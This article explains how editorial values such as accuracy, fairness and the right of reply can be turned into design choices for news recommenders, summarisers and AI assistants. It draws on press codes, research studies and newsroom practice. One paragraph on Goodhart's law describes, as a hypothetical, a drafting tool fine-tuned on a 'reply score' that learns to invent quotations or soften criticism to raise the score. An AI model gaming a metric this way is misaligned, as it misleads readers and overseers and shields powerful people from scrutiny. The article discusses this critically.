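# Building journalistic values such as accuracy and fairness into AI systems

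## What does it mean to build a journalistic value into an AI system?

News organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which stories each reader sees, summarise articles and draft text. Technology companies use it in chatbots that answer questions about the news. Journalists hold this kind of work to editorial values, the norms a news organisation sets for its journalism, such as accuracy, fairness, impartiality, independence and accountability. Building one of these values into an AI system means making design choices for the sake of that value, and making them well enough that the system serves it in normal use. But editors wrote their codes for people, who can check a claim, ring the person accused and admit a mistake. For software, someone has to find a counterpart to each of these acts in data, formulas or instructions.

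### What editorial codes require

Journalism codes differ in whether they are enforced and by whom. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a membership body in the United States, offers its code as voluntary guidance and says that the First Amendment rules out legal enforcement (SPJ, 2014). In Britain, publishers that join the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a press regulator, agree by contract to follow the rules in the Editors’ Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025). British broadcasters answer to Ofcom, a statutory regulator, whose *Section five* (2021) contains its rules on impartiality and accuracy.

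All three codes require accuracy and pair it with a duty to correct mistakes. The British press code requires publications to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information", so accuracy there is partly a matter of conduct. The duty extends to headlines that the text does not support. IPSO judged conduct when it upheld a complaint against the trade publication Press Gazette over an alleged admission of a sexual offence. Press Gazette reported that IPSO found it had not taken sufficient care, and noted that an email sent before publication had left the allegation out. SPJ likewise told journalists to verify information before releasing it, and to take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify when summarising a story. The advice on summarising predates AI summaries by several years but applies directly to them.

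In these codes, fairness is mostly a duty journalists have to the people in a story. SPJ expected reporters to seek out anyone they criticise and let them respond. British publishers must offer a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies when someone reasonably asks for one.

Due impartiality is a stricter and less widespread norm. For Ofcom, impartiality means not favouring one side over another, and "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time. On major political controversies, they must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give each due weight, either within one programme or across clearly linked and timely ones. The British press code, however, protects newspapers' freedom to be partisan, provided they distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact. Organisations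 that share the norm also rank it differently. The BBC's 2025 editorial guidelines put impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

Independence means keeping outside interests away from news judgement. SPJ's list of things to avoid or refuse includes conflicts of interest, gifts, and favoured treatment for advertisers and donors. Accountability means explaining decisions to the public, responding quickly to questions about accuracy and fairness, and correcting errors prominently.

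SPJ's members approved a new version of its code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. It keeps the old code's four principles (seek truth and report it, minimise harm, act independently, be accountable and transparent), according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). AI was one of the reasons for the revision, but the drafters left the term out because they feared it would date the text. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) quotes the draft's alternative wording, which makes journalists "ethically responsible for their work" whatever tools they use. IPSO takes a similar position, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, that "people not technology should make the final decisions". Both positions establish who is responsible for a bad summary, but not how a developer can make a good one.

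### Accuracy and fairness in machine learning

Accuracy and fairness have different meanings in these codes from the ones developers are used to. In research on recommender systems, software that picks items for users, accuracy traditionally means success at predicting what a user will choose. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) describes the standard task as predicting a user's next click from a record of past interactions. In a typical test, researchers hide some of each reader's clicks, have the system predict them from the rest, and count the correct predictions. Correctly predicting a click on a false story therefore raises the accuracy score. The same chapter cites a review of 183 papers on "beyond accuracy" values in news recommenders. The phrase means that the researchers care about something besides predicting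 clicks, though an editor might read it as a willingness to abandon the truth.

Fairness in machine learning usually means parity between groups. One common version, demographic parity, requires a system to select members of two groups at the same rate. For a recommender that promotes columnists, it could read:

P(promoted | written by a woman) = P(promoted | written by a man)

Other mathematical definitions of fairness compare error rates instead of selection rates. All of them apply to many decisions taken together, whereas the right of reply belongs to one person in one story. A system could satisfy such a definition exactly even if every article it promoted accused somebody without printing their reply. Conversely, giving two political parties equal exposure might breach due impartiality where the evidence or the subject calls for unequal weight. Editorial codes do have rules about groups.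 The Editors' Code of Practice Committee puts them in a separate clause on discrimination, which forbids prejudicial references to race, religion, disability and similar characteristics, and bars mention of such details unless they are relevant to the story. That clause governs how journalists describe people, so a publisher could follow it without equalising any rates.

### Recommenders, summarisers and assistants

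A news recommender scores the available articles and shows each reader the highest-scoring ones first. Bastian and colleagues sort these systems by where the score comes from. Popularity-based systems count clicks, as in a "most read" box, and need no information about the reader. Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar reading habits have read. Semantic filtering looks for articles whose content resembles what the reader has already chosen, which can deepen knowledge of a topic but can also make recommendations repetitive. Hybrid systems combine these signals. The differences matter for any claim about harm. A "most read" box cannot trap a reader in a personal bubble, because everyone sees the same box, but people can manipulate it with fake clicks.

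A news summariser usually relies on a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to generate, summarise and rewrite it. The Norwegian public broadcaster NRK, for example, has published article summaries generated with technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A newsroom's software sends the model an article with instructions about length, tone and what to include. The model produces the summary piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. This process does not check the finished summary against the article, so someone has to design that check separately. Bastian and colleagues see a real difference between summarisers and recommenders. Developers can write down a recommender's ranking formula, whereas a language model remains a black box even though they can adjust its instructions in many ways.

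An AI assistant is a general chatbot or AI search tool that answers questions, including ones about the news. Some answers draw only on what the language model learned in training, which may be out of date. For current events, the assistant typically turns the question into a search, retrieves passages from web pages and has the model compose an answer from them, often with links. It therefore selects sources, as a recommender does, and rewrites them, as a summariser does, in a single step that the reader mostly cannot see. The company that runs the assistant decides how this works, and the newsrooms whose reporting ends up in the answers usually have no part in those decisions.

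### Where a value can enter

Builders of these systems make value-laden choices at several points, though a system need not include all of them. Re-ranking, for example, is used mainly in recommenders.

| Place | What the builders decide there | An example from news |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts or clicks the system learns from | Leaving out articles that the paper later retracted |
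| Objective | Which quantity the training tries to raise or lower | Predicted clicks, reading time or new subscriptions |
| Fine-tuning | Which further examples adjust a model that already works | Pairs of articles and summaries that editors approved |
| Re-ranking rules | How a later step reorders a recommender's list | Moving a major public-interest story into the top five |
| System prompt | Which standing instructions a language model receives before any user writes to it | An instruction to attribute every allegation |
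| Interface | What readers see and what they can change | A link to the full article, or a visible correction |
| Tests | Which results block a release | Counting any summary that turns a charge into a conviction as a failure |

These places differ in how strictly they enforce a value. A re-ranking rule runs as written every time, while an instruction in a system prompt only makes the wanted behaviour more likely. An objective has a broader effect than either because it shapes everything the system learns, but it has to be expressed as a number. Bastian and colleagues ask whether a recommender should aim for clicks, perhaps to sell subscriptions, or for better-informed citizens, and how anyone would measure how well informed people are. In practice, developers settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a value they cannot measure directly.

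How much a newsroom can change also varies. A newsroom that builds its own recommender can work on nearly every row of the table. One that rents a language model from a technology company can write the system prompt, design the interface, run tests and sometimes fine-tune the model, but the supplier chooses the training data and the original objective.

### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method for making such choices deliberately. The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards. Its users identify the people a technology will affect, find out what those people value and where their values conflict, and use the findings to shape the design from the start. For journalism, Bastian and colleagues likewise want editorial values included in the first design rather than added later as fixes.

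*AI should embody our values*, a study by Komatsu, Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues (2020), shows an early stage of value-sensitive design. The researchers drew 16 values from the codes of the news agencies Reuters and Associated Press and from a well-known book on journalism, printed each on a card and used the cards in interviews with 11 British journalists. In a pilot, journalism students had talked readily about the values but struggled to connect them with AI, which was then rare in newsrooms. So the researchers added four cards describing imaginary but feasible tools, such as a "Newsworthiness Detector" that suggested topics from social media. The 16 values did not include "accuracy" or "fairness". The nearest were truth, veracity and impartiality, which suggests how much interpretation happens before anyone writes code. The sample was small and left out readers and the subjects of news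 stories, whom a full value-sensitive design would consult.

Komatsu and colleagues also looked at earlier tools for journalists and found none that were explicitly designed to incorporate journalistic values. One system scored events for newsworthiness by their topicality, "outlierness", interestingness and personalisation. Its designers had not explained how those four measures related to newsworthiness, so an editor could not judge whether the score actually measured it.

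Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI* that designers need a framework as well as a set of values. The framework, such as a theory of democracy or human rights, would explain why the values matter and to what end. They expect that designers without one will struggle to define a value like "diversity", weigh it against a rival value, or judge whether the technology has advanced it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) call value-sensitive design an established method but argue that it needs to be modified somewhat for AI, particularly machine learning. One reason is that a system that keeps learning from its users can drift away from a value its designers successfully built in.

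### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel also distinguishes intended, realised and embodied values, which helps in judging whether designers have built a value into a system. An intended value is one the designers meant the system to serve. A realised value is one the system brings about in use. A value is embodied when the designers designed the system for it and the system, properly used, serves it because of that design. Good intentions are not enough to judge by, since well-meaning designers can make a bad product. Outcomes alone also mislead, because they arrive late and may owe more to misuse or accident than to the system.

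Suppose a regional paper puts a three-line AI summary above each court report. Accuracy is an intended value, so the editors write a system prompt that tells the model to use only facts from the article. The tool does not yet embody accuracy, because in trials one summary in fifty still turns "charged with fraud" into "guilty of fraud". The developers add a step that compares every statement about guilt with the article and holds back any summary that does not match. In new trials the error disappears, so the tool now embodies accuracy, at least on this point. A month after launch, prosecutors drop a case, and a reporter updates the article but forgets to generate a new summary. For two days readers see a charge that no longer exists, so accuracy is not realised even though the editors intended it and the tool embodied it.

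Each of these failures has its own remedy. The false convictions called for a change in the design, because no change in the reporters' habits would have prevented them. The stale summary might need only a better routine, though the developers could also make the tool update the summary whenever an article changes. Now suppose a defendant complains that the summaries always leave out the denial, which reporters tend to put in the eighth paragraph, and that nobody thought of fairness when commissioning the tool. The editors then have to add fairness to the values they originally intended.

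That last case also shows a weakness in the account. If a value, or its opposite, counts as embodied only when somebody designed for it, then the summariser does not embody unfairness, however regularly it drops denials. Nor does a recommender that unintentionally narrows its readers' view of the world. But without the condition about intention, a bread knife would embody killing. Van de Poel answers that once a harm occurs systematically, designers have a duty to design against it, and a system they leave unchanged fails to embody the value it should. That is probably enough for a newsroom, which has the same duty to fix the tool whether it embodies unfairness or fails to embody fairness. Another objection is that the idea of embedding treats values as fixed things to insert into a machine, when technology and society change each other. Editors who spend years tuning a "relevance" score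 may well come to mean something new by relevance. The three terms would still be usable, but the editors would have to revisit the intended value from time to time instead of writing it down once.

The condition about intention matters for AI assistants. An assistant may often report a defendant's denial only because the articles it retrieved contained one. If its developer never designed it to do that, the fairness is realised but not embodied, and the next update could remove it without anyone at the company noticing a fault.

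## Why is an editorial code hard to turn into a specification?

A specification describes what a system must do, precisely enough that two people testing it separately should reach the same verdict. Editorial codes rarely meet that standard, and their drafters did not mean them to. They wrote for journalists, who already know roughly what a fair story looks like and want help with difficult cases.

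### Loose wording

In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026), one of the people revising SPJ's voluntary code defended its lack of enforcement, saying newsrooms should be free to write guidelines that suit their own mission and culture. Hundreds of newsrooms have adopted or adapted the code, which would be harder to do if it set specific rules, for example on the number of sources a story needs. A developer might do better to start from a single employer's code, since employers' codes, SPJ notes, are much more specific and carry penalties.

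Codes also mix ideals with minimum standards. Indiana University Media School's *The problem is the writing* points to an older SPJ code that called truth "our ultimate goal" and also allowed no excuse for inaccuracy. A journalist can accept both statements, but a developer cannot use both to set a pass mark for a summariser, because a tool that improves from 95% to 97% correct statements gets closer to the goal and still fails the minimum standard.

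Editorial rules also depend on context. In July 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, published a draft code for the BBC's websites, apps and social media accounts, the *BBC Online Material Code* (2026). Ofcom does not try to cover every case in it and warns the BBC against reading any rule in isolation. The BBC may publish potentially offensive material only if the context justifies it. Ofcom lists ten things that context includes, from the audience's likely expectations to how long the material stays available, but says the list is incomplete. A developer could store some of the ten as data, such as the age of an item, but because the list is open-ended, no set of data fields will be enough to capture context.

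### Values in conflict

SPJ's 2014 code asked journalists to balance a suspect's right to a fair trial against the public's right to know, without indicating how much either weighs. Editors settle this story by story. Software often needs the answer in advance, as a number. Suppose a developer scores a drafting tool on accuracy and speed, each measured from 0 to 1:

score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × speed

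Under this formula, a gain of 0.07 in speed makes up for a loss of 0.03 in accuracy. The developer could instead require accuracy of at least 0.99 and try to raise speed within that limit. This is closer to how editors talk about accuracy, but someone still has to choose the minimum, and none of the codes described so far gives a figure.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, add that conflicts arise between groups of people and between time scales. Entertaining items may satisfy readers today, while informative ones may do them more good over time. A single weight for "reader benefit" would hide the choice between short-term and long-term benefit.

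Research on newsroom tools contains many such conflicts. In *Values as Problems, Principles, and Tensions in Sociotechnical System Design for Journalism*, Nishal and Diakopoulos (2025) screened 1,406 publications and kept 93 studies that contributed to the design of tools for gathering or producing news. Nishal coded what the users and designers in these studies cared about into 36 overlapping themes, and further rounds of coding reduced these to ten values: independence, accuracy, objectivity, comprehensive coverage, transparency and accountability, creative gratification, efficiency, inclusivity, privacy and newsworthiness. Fairness is not on the list, though objectivity is probably the closest to it.

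Accuracy conflicts with efficiency in two ways. Pressure to publish quickly leaves less time for checking, and automation meant to save time can create new checking work. In one of the 93 studies, a template-writing tool meant to free journalists for creative work gave them errors to correct instead. Accuracy can also conflict with inclusive sourcing, because reporters who want to be sure of their facts go back to sources they have already verified, who tend to be familiar. Some designers propose showing reporters a source's institutional affiliation and past contributions as signs of credibility. That might well improve accuracy, but a tool that ranked sources on these signs would push newcomers down the list, even if no one had decided to exclude them.

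Even a single value can require different products. Nishal and Diakopoulos found that accountability sometimes meant helping reporters investigate powerful people and sometimes meant explaining an algorithm to readers. A developer told to "support accountability" could reasonably build a tool for either purpose.

The review shows where tensions occur but not how large they are. Its search ended in August 2023, before newsrooms had much experience with generative AI, and it left out news distribution. A separate review, *Where are the Values?* (Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), covers news recommenders. Nishal and Diakopoulos report that few of the tools help a newsroom agree on what objectivity means or measure whether it has achieved it, a gap that matters particularly here.

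### The right of reply as a target

Some editorial norms govern how journalists behave rather than the text they produce. The fairness rules in Ofcom's *Section seven* (2021) concern how broadcasters treat the people and organisations a programme affects, rather than what the audience sees and hears, so a viewer could watch the whole programme and still not know whether it was fair.

The right of reply to criticism is a norm of this kind. Suppose a newsroom asks an engineer to make its AI-assisted articles respect SPJ's version, the duty to "diligently seek" a response to criticism, and the engineer proposes a score:

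reply score = criticised parties quoted ÷ criticised parties mentioned

To measure whether an article gave criticised people a chance to respond, an engineer first has to decide what counts as criticism. Read literally, SPJ's wording would require a theatre critic to contact the lead actor before publishing a negative review. Ofcom's threshold is higher. In a complaint against the broadcaster KTV, it considered whether a guest's comments amounted to "significant allegations", BizAsia reported. The British press code does not specifically require journalists to contact people before publication, according to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *Codebook 2026*, a handbook of IPSO rulings, although failing to do so can breach the duty to take care over accuracy. The same article might therefore contain three criticised parties under one code and none under another.

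The engineer must also decide who the party is, which is harder for a football crowd than for a hotel chain with a press office. When the Daily Record accused Rangers supporters of "mob rule" outside a stadium, there was no obvious person to ask for a reply. IPSO upheld a complaint because the paper had not found anyone with a first-hand account to support the story.

The engineer must also decide how long the system should wait for a reply. Mail Online contacted Premier Inn's press office an hour and a half before publishing a claim that a hotel had turned homeless people away. The comment arrived too late, and the story proved inaccurate. IPSO ruled the time inadequate because the story was not urgent, but indicated that breaking news might justify a short deadline. A fixed time limit can't capture that distinction, so the engineer would also have to define "urgent", which is about as vague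 as "fair".

A specification would have to allow for exceptions to the practice of seeking comment from people before publishing claims about them. The Argus, a Brighton paper, never managed to reach an animal welfare campaigner it wrote about. IPSO rejected the campaigner's complaint because the claims concerned public social media comments that the campaigner did not dispute having made. The makers of an undercover programme for the Northern Irish broadcaster UTV deliberately did not seek comment on some claims because, Press Gazette reported, a warning would have frustrated the investigation. A rule with no exceptions would forbid this, while a rule with an exception for "the public interest" would still need an editor to decide when it applies.

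An editor also has to decide where in the story to put a reply. IPSO found no breach when the Daily Mail printed Tony Blair's denial of a claim about a parliamentary inquiry and made clear that the claim was disputed. The engineer's score would be the same for a four-word denial in the last line.

Finally, the engineer has to decide what counts as proof. The magazine That's Life told IPSO it had read a first-person story back to the woman it was about, but it had no recording, only an unsigned and undated text. IPSO did not rely on the read-back. KTV gave Ofcom no evidence that it had sought a response. A system that checked whether this duty had been met would need a record of who contacted whom, when, about which allegation, and what the reply was, and articles don't reliably include any of these details.

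### What goes wrong when a system optimises a proxy

The reply score is a proxy, and it can be too low or too high. In an article about an Ofcom complaint against the broadcaster Talk, Byline Times (2026) said it had contacted three parties for comment, but one was unavailable and two did not respond. A program searching that article for replies would find none, even though the reporter had asked for them. Another reporter who contacted nobody could get full marks by copying a sentence from a company's old press release.

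These errors may be tolerable while editors only monitor the score. Reporters usually quote people because they have called them, so a quotation is decent evidence of a call. That connection weakens once somebody optimises the score, because a measure becomes less informative when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If developers fine-tuned a drafting tool to raise its reply score, the tool could learn to dig up old statements or invent new ones. It could also shrink the denominator by softening criticism until it no longer counts as criticism. The score would rise without anyone having been called for comment, and powerful people would face less scrutiny.

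The engineer can patch the score by counting "did not respond to a request for comment" as equal to a quotation. That lets the Byline Times article pass, but a language model can easily write that sentence whether or not it is true. So the engineer requires a matching entry in a contact log. An automatic email sent at three in the morning is then enough to pass, so the engineer adds a minimum wait, which brings back the problem of the hotel. Each patch makes the score depend less on the text and more on the reporting procedure, which it should have checked from the start.

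Part of the duty can be checked in the text. Giving someone a chance to respond remains the reporter's job, but a summariser can preserve a response that the reporter obtained. A tester can compare the summary with the article to check a narrow rule such as "If a summary repeats an allegation, it must include any reply the article reports."

### Stray's case against written principles

Jonathan Stray, who was lead author on *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, has argued elsewhere that written principles are inadequate as specifications for news recommenders. Technical specialists have to translate them into software, and in doing so they make consequential decisions about values. If the engineer in the example chose a 90-minute wait, or let an old press release count as a reply, they would be making editorial policy, possibly without noticing.

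As a remedy, Stray proposes that journalists and technologists work together to make the kinds of metrics, data sets, feedback methods, and evaluation protocols that engineers already use to steer a system. These are much more precise than principles, and a journalist can help make them without knowing how to design an algorithm.

For the right of reply, editors might go through 500 old articles and their contact records, mark each criticised party and judge whether it had a fair chance to answer. They would not have to define "significant allegation", because their markings would show which allegations they consider significant. The metric could be how often the system's warnings match the editors' judgements. Feedback could come from a form on which people named in a story report a missing reply. The protocol would set in advance which articles to test, who judges them and how many failures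 stop a release.

Practical experience lends this some support. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us...* (2025), a paper on building a recommender, describes rich data about each item as a natural basis for editorial control. Public data sets that take editorial values into account have also started to appear, as in the competition described in *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024).

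But engineers can still make value decisions while preparing the data, such as how to fill gaps and which articles to hold back for testing. The same 2025 paper criticizes researchers for often leaving such steps undocumented. Joint work can also lapse. Nishal and Diakopoulos recount how journalists at La Nación in Argentina helped design a tool that measured audience response, but later changes made without them damaged their creative satisfaction and sense of job security. A jointly agreed metric is also still a proxy, so a system can exploit it just as it would one that an engineer made alone.

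### A newsfeed derived from the SPJ code

If Stray is right, starting from a code of ethics is unlikely to get anyone far. Diakopoulos and other researchers tried something close to that in *Leveraging Professional Ethics for Responsible AI*, an opinion article for computing professionals. They used SPJ's four principles to sketch a newsfeed for a social media platform.

| SPJ principle | Features they propose | Data or measurements they propose |
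|---|---|---|
| Seek truth and report it | Disinformation filters; staff who review posts that attract exceptional attention | Fact-checkers' annotations; regular quality ratings of sampled posts |
| Minimise harm | Software that stops the feed from amplifying posts about private victims of crime or abuse | Effects of the filtering; engagement across political lines |
| Act independently | Labels showing who owns and funds each source | A database of sources; users' exposure to different types, such as foreign media |
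| Be accountable and transparent | Staff who explain the algorithm's errors to the public | Published audits; exposure to disinformation |

The sketch shows that a code can quickly yield a useful list of features. It also supports much of Stray's argument, because getting from the first column to the last required decisions that SPJ never made. Engagement across political lines would rise if opponents insulted each other more. Exposure to foreign media is a weak measure of independence, since the BBC is also foreign to an American reader. The design also omits SPJ's duty to seek a response from people facing criticism. That duty depends on a reporting procedure, and a platform that doesn't report the stories in its feed has no obvious point at which to carry it out.

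Diakopoulos and his co-authors acknowledge that principles can be vague and can hide conflicts. They use professional codes only to set a project's rough direction before further work with the people affected, and they also want clear definitions, suitable data sets and audits. Their approach is close to Stray's remedy, with the code as a starting point for the conversation. Their proposal is only a design, so it offers no evidence about how such a feed would behave.

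### Do language models weaken the argument?

Stray's objection assumes that a programmer has to turn words into software. With a language model, an editor can write "never present an allegation as fact" directly in a system prompt, and the model will usually act on it. *Leveraging Professional Ethics for Responsible AI* goes further and suggests fine-tuning generative models to match the expectations of particular professions.

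This does give editors more direct control. They can revise an instruction in minutes and see what changes. They can also write their decisions about the right of reply into the prompt, including what counts as an allegation and which exceptions apply. But if they write only "be fair to people we criticise", the answers to those questions will depend on the model's training, which the newsroom probably did not control. The answers may vary between articles or change when the supplier updates the model. An instruction to be politically neutral leaves at least as much undecided.

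A prompt also cannot supply missing facts. A model that has only the article cannot check whether anyone asked the company for comment. A newsroom could let an AI agent send the request and log the answer, but the newsroom would have to specify how long the agent should wait.

So language models weaken Stray's claim about who must do the translating, but principles still leave the important decisions open. The problem gets worse in one respect, because an editor can find an engineer's 90-minute deadline in the software and object to it, whereas nobody has written down how a model interprets "fair". The marked articles that Stray recommends would help here too. Editors could put some in the prompt as examples and use the rest to check whether the model judges them as the editors did.

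## Who decides which values a news system follows?

Stray wants journalists and technologists to develop metrics and tests together. In a large news organisation, that usually involves at least three groups. Editors know how the organisation's values apply to a particular story, data scientists choose the data and the algorithm, and product managers decide what the system is for and which metric to judge it by. A data scientist can change the algorithm without noticing that its recommendations have become worse journalism, and an editor who rejects those recommendations may not know what in the algorithm produced them. If the two disagree, the product manager's choice of metric may determine who gets their way.

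### How the BBC approves a recommender

The BBC makes or commissions everything its recommenders can recommend, so editors have already checked each item. The risk is in how the software combines them, since it may promote some heavily and bury others, or put a distressing story where it does not belong. The team that builds the recommenders reported in 2023 that it had found no established set of metrics for the BBC's public service values, so it tried to prevent these problems by making editors' approval a condition of launch.

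Work begins with a meeting of data scientists, editors and product managers. The data scientists then test candidate algorithms on past data, comparing how well each predicts what people chose and how much of the catalogue it recommends. An algorithm may predict well but recommend little of the catalogue, for instance by sticking to popular programmes, so editors and product managers from the service that will use the recommender help choose between the candidates. Editors and data scientists also log editorial issues, the rules they agreed and how the code implements those rules.

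Next, editors may audit the content, including the labels the software uses to identify each item's topic. They list items meant to be hard for the recommender, such as stories with political, legal or distressing content. Data scientists run a prototype on sample content, and editors score each recommendation and add comments in an internal web tool. The data scientists then adjust the algorithm or add business rules, which are fixed instructions to block, promote or demote certain kinds of content, and the editors score the new results.

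They repeat this over several sessions until the scores reach a threshold. Editors and product managers then monitor the recommender's output, and the team launches it to the public only once it has met a quality threshold for a certain number of weeks in a row. The team does not specify this quality threshold or the number of weeks in its account.

Editors have a say in this process, and earlier fieldwork suggests that the BBC put its values ahead of model performance. In *A Question of Design*, Gutierrez Lopez, Porlezza and colleagues (2022) studied journalists and technologists at the BBC and interviewed journalists at The Times in 2019 and 2020. A BBC data science lead told them that the team had chosen "less performing" models because they complied better with the BBC's values. This is one person's account, and it includes no figures for the lost performance. Another BBC technologist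 aimed to build tools that did a specific job for journalists without "enshrining editorial judgements such as impartiality in the tool itself", and he expected the journalists to supply the impartiality.

### What happens to the editors' score after launch

Once a recommender is live, the BBC team measures its success by click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click. The team calls this naive. Its product managers say the measure covers only a single session and that optimising for it may mean showing people things they already knew they wanted. They have considered measuring whether recommendations bring people back within a given period, but expect that to be limited too. The team is working on better measures and expects progress to be slow in an organisation of the BBC's size.

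This gives the two kinds of evidence unequal weight. Suppose editors must rate a recommender at least 4 out of 5. One version scores 4.8 and another 4.1, so both pass, but the second gets 3% more clicks. Because clicks are the only measure of success after launch, the second version is judged better. An editor who preferred the first could still object, but would have no current measurement to support the objection. The BBC could avoid this by having editors score samples from live recommenders indefinitely and reporting the scores next to the clicks, though editors would need time set aside for this.

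Click-through rate also fits badly with the BBC's duty to serve everyone in the UK, whose households fund it through a licence fee. The average click-through rate can rise while recommendations get worse for a small group. The product managers say they have no good solution for serving everyone. The team believes that mixing the three professions improves the recommendations, but it has not measured whether this is true.

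### Different professions, different values

People from different professions may also agree on a value but mean different things by it. For *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA*, Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh (2021) interviewed 17 people at two quality newspapers, the Dutch financial daily Het Financieele Dagblad (FD) and the Swiss Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ). The interviews took place in 2018 and 2019, when both papers were designing or redesigning recommenders. The interviewees included journalists, data scientists, product managers and user-experience researchers. They looked through 34 value cards and picked the ones they thought mattered most for a recommender.

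Trust was a popular choice, but data scientists linked it to careful handling of readers' data, user-experience researchers to transparency, and journalists and product managers to the quality of the journalism. A team that agreed to "build trust" could therefore start three different projects. Staff disagreed more openly about personal relevance. Those outside the newsroom saw it as the reason to have a recommender at all, whereas one journalist said the most important thing was that personalisation "does not become too personal".

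Journalists wanted the design to protect editorial autonomy. Staff in other jobs tended to see autonomy as a principle for the whole organisation rather than one specific to the recommender, a view that could leave it out of the specification altogether. Staff also disagreed over whether FD had a public role. Journalists raised the duty to give readers an overview of what should matter to everyone, while a product owner said the paper had no such role and served a very specific target group.

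The journalists' best example concerned fairness. Editors thought an investigation into misconduct by the chief executive of a large Dutch company was sound and important to publish, but worried that it would do disproportionate damage to his career. In print, they could place the story less prominently or leave out the large photograph. A journalist could not see how a recommender would take that concern into account, since readers find such stories very interesting. A developer could probably add a field for editors to limit a story's prominence, but the product manager would then have to accept fewer clicks on the stories that attract the most.

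All seven journalists in the study worked at FD, so some of the differences between professions may be differences between the newspapers. Bastian and colleagues conclude that no single design would suit every newsroom, and that each organisation has to discuss and decide on its own values before building them into a system.

### Why business goals often come first

Discussion does not guarantee that editorial values will take priority. *Balancing Needs and Values* (van Es and Nguyen, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and the technical team at a leading Dutch online news platform that was developing value-driven recommendations. The platform tended to prioritize technical work that served immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen found practical reasons for this, and no ill intent or unwillingness to explore other values. Some of those involved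 also had misconceptions about how recommenders work.

Interviews with people who build recommenders suggest that practical limits can affect which values a news system follows. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel, the Los Angeles Times and the Nordic media group Schibsted. More than half named data or infrastructure as a problem. One product manager wanted recommendations to keep people on the platform over time, but could measure only fairly short-term results such as clicks and plays. Another organisation had four data scientists, all generalists because the product needed constant changes. A team like that can start optimising for clicks immediately because it already records them, but to optimise for well-informed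 readers it would first have to develop a measure and find someone with time to maintain it.

Still, some organisations decided against personalisation. One removed it after six months because, an engineer said, it "goes against the ethos of our organization in a way". Its readers now all see the same selection and can filter it by topic. Another avoided it partly because it did not want to collect much personal data. These decisions may have been possible partly because they needed no new metric.

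### Rules written after something goes wrong

Editors at the organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied had most of their influence through business rules, which almost all the interviewees described as crucial. Some rules are simple, such as an expiry time for weather stories. Others are introduced after an embarrassing recommendation. One data scientist recalled a recommender that matched articles by their content and linked a story about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors told the team that this might be inappropriate, and the data scientist agreed that the system should not link everything about Jewish people to the Holocaust.

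The algorithm probably rated the two articles a good match because they shared a subject. Both may also have been accurate and fair. The problem arose only when they appeared together, so an editor who checked each article separately would have missed it. A rule to prevent this is also hard to write. A ban on linking attacks on Jews to Holocaust coverage would catch this pair, but it would also catch an article in which a Holocaust survivor responds to the arson. Someone has to decide how much good journalism the rule may block.

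The same policy can also end up written as several different rules. One organisation does not want to promote a political persuasion, so it never shows a row of recommendations headed "if you liked" and the name of a politics programme. Different teams had written similar rules in different ways for different recommenders, so if editors changed the policy, they would need to know about every version.

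Other decisions may never reach an editor. The usual "most read" list counts clicks over the past 24 hours. One engineer noticed that, as a result, the top story at four in the afternoon was often the one that had been popular the day before. A shorter period would favour newer stories. An editor would recognise the length of the period as a choice about the front page, but it appears in the software only as a number of hours.

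Three of the nine organisations had internal dashboards that helped engineers and editors discuss what the system was doing. At one, editors looked at visualisations of recommendations to spot inappropriate pairings. At another, the technical team used data to explain why an article that editors had expected to do well had failed to attract young readers. Such explanations are useful, but they can also influence editors' judgement. Editors who see them every day may start to value the stories that the model ranks highly.

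Readers had little direct say. One data scientist claimed that every news site had tried giving users full control and then dropped it because it made it harder for the newsroom to push a story it thought important. Kareem and colleagues mainly interviewed technical staff, so the evidence that editors had a central role comes mostly from the staff whom editors were supposed to be influencing. Interviews with editors would be a useful check on this evidence.

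### Knowledge silos

A knowledge silo forms when one part of an organisation holds information that others need but cannot easily get. *Knowledge Silos as a Barrier to Responsible AI Practices in Journalism?* (Dodds, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2025) explores the problem through 14 interviews with editors, managers and journalists at four Dutch news organisations: de Telegraaf, de Volkskrant, NOS and RTL Nederland. It describes four ways silos occur: an individual may keep expertise to themselves, departments may fail to communicate, incompatible software may trap information, or the culture may discourage sharing.

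The other interview studies contain examples of most of these. A product manager told Kareem and colleagues that newsrooms did not always know about machine-generated articles because the company's news brands worked in isolation from each other. A data scientist said the back-end systems were largely separate from the data systems. A BBC journalist asked Gutierrez Lopez and colleagues what incentive reporters would have to give their scoops to other teams, and could not imagine them doing so. Better software would not solve this last problem, because reporters have a good reason not to share their scoops.

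A newsroom should still keep some boundaries between departments. Specialists need time for their own work, and Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that separate departments can make a large organisation more efficient. But those departments may not share information with each other. An engineer who has never heard about the chief executive's case will not think to add a prominence limit, and editors will not ask for one if they don't know it is possible. Dodds and colleagues call for better structures for sharing information about AI at every level of a news organisation, though they present their evidence as exploratory.

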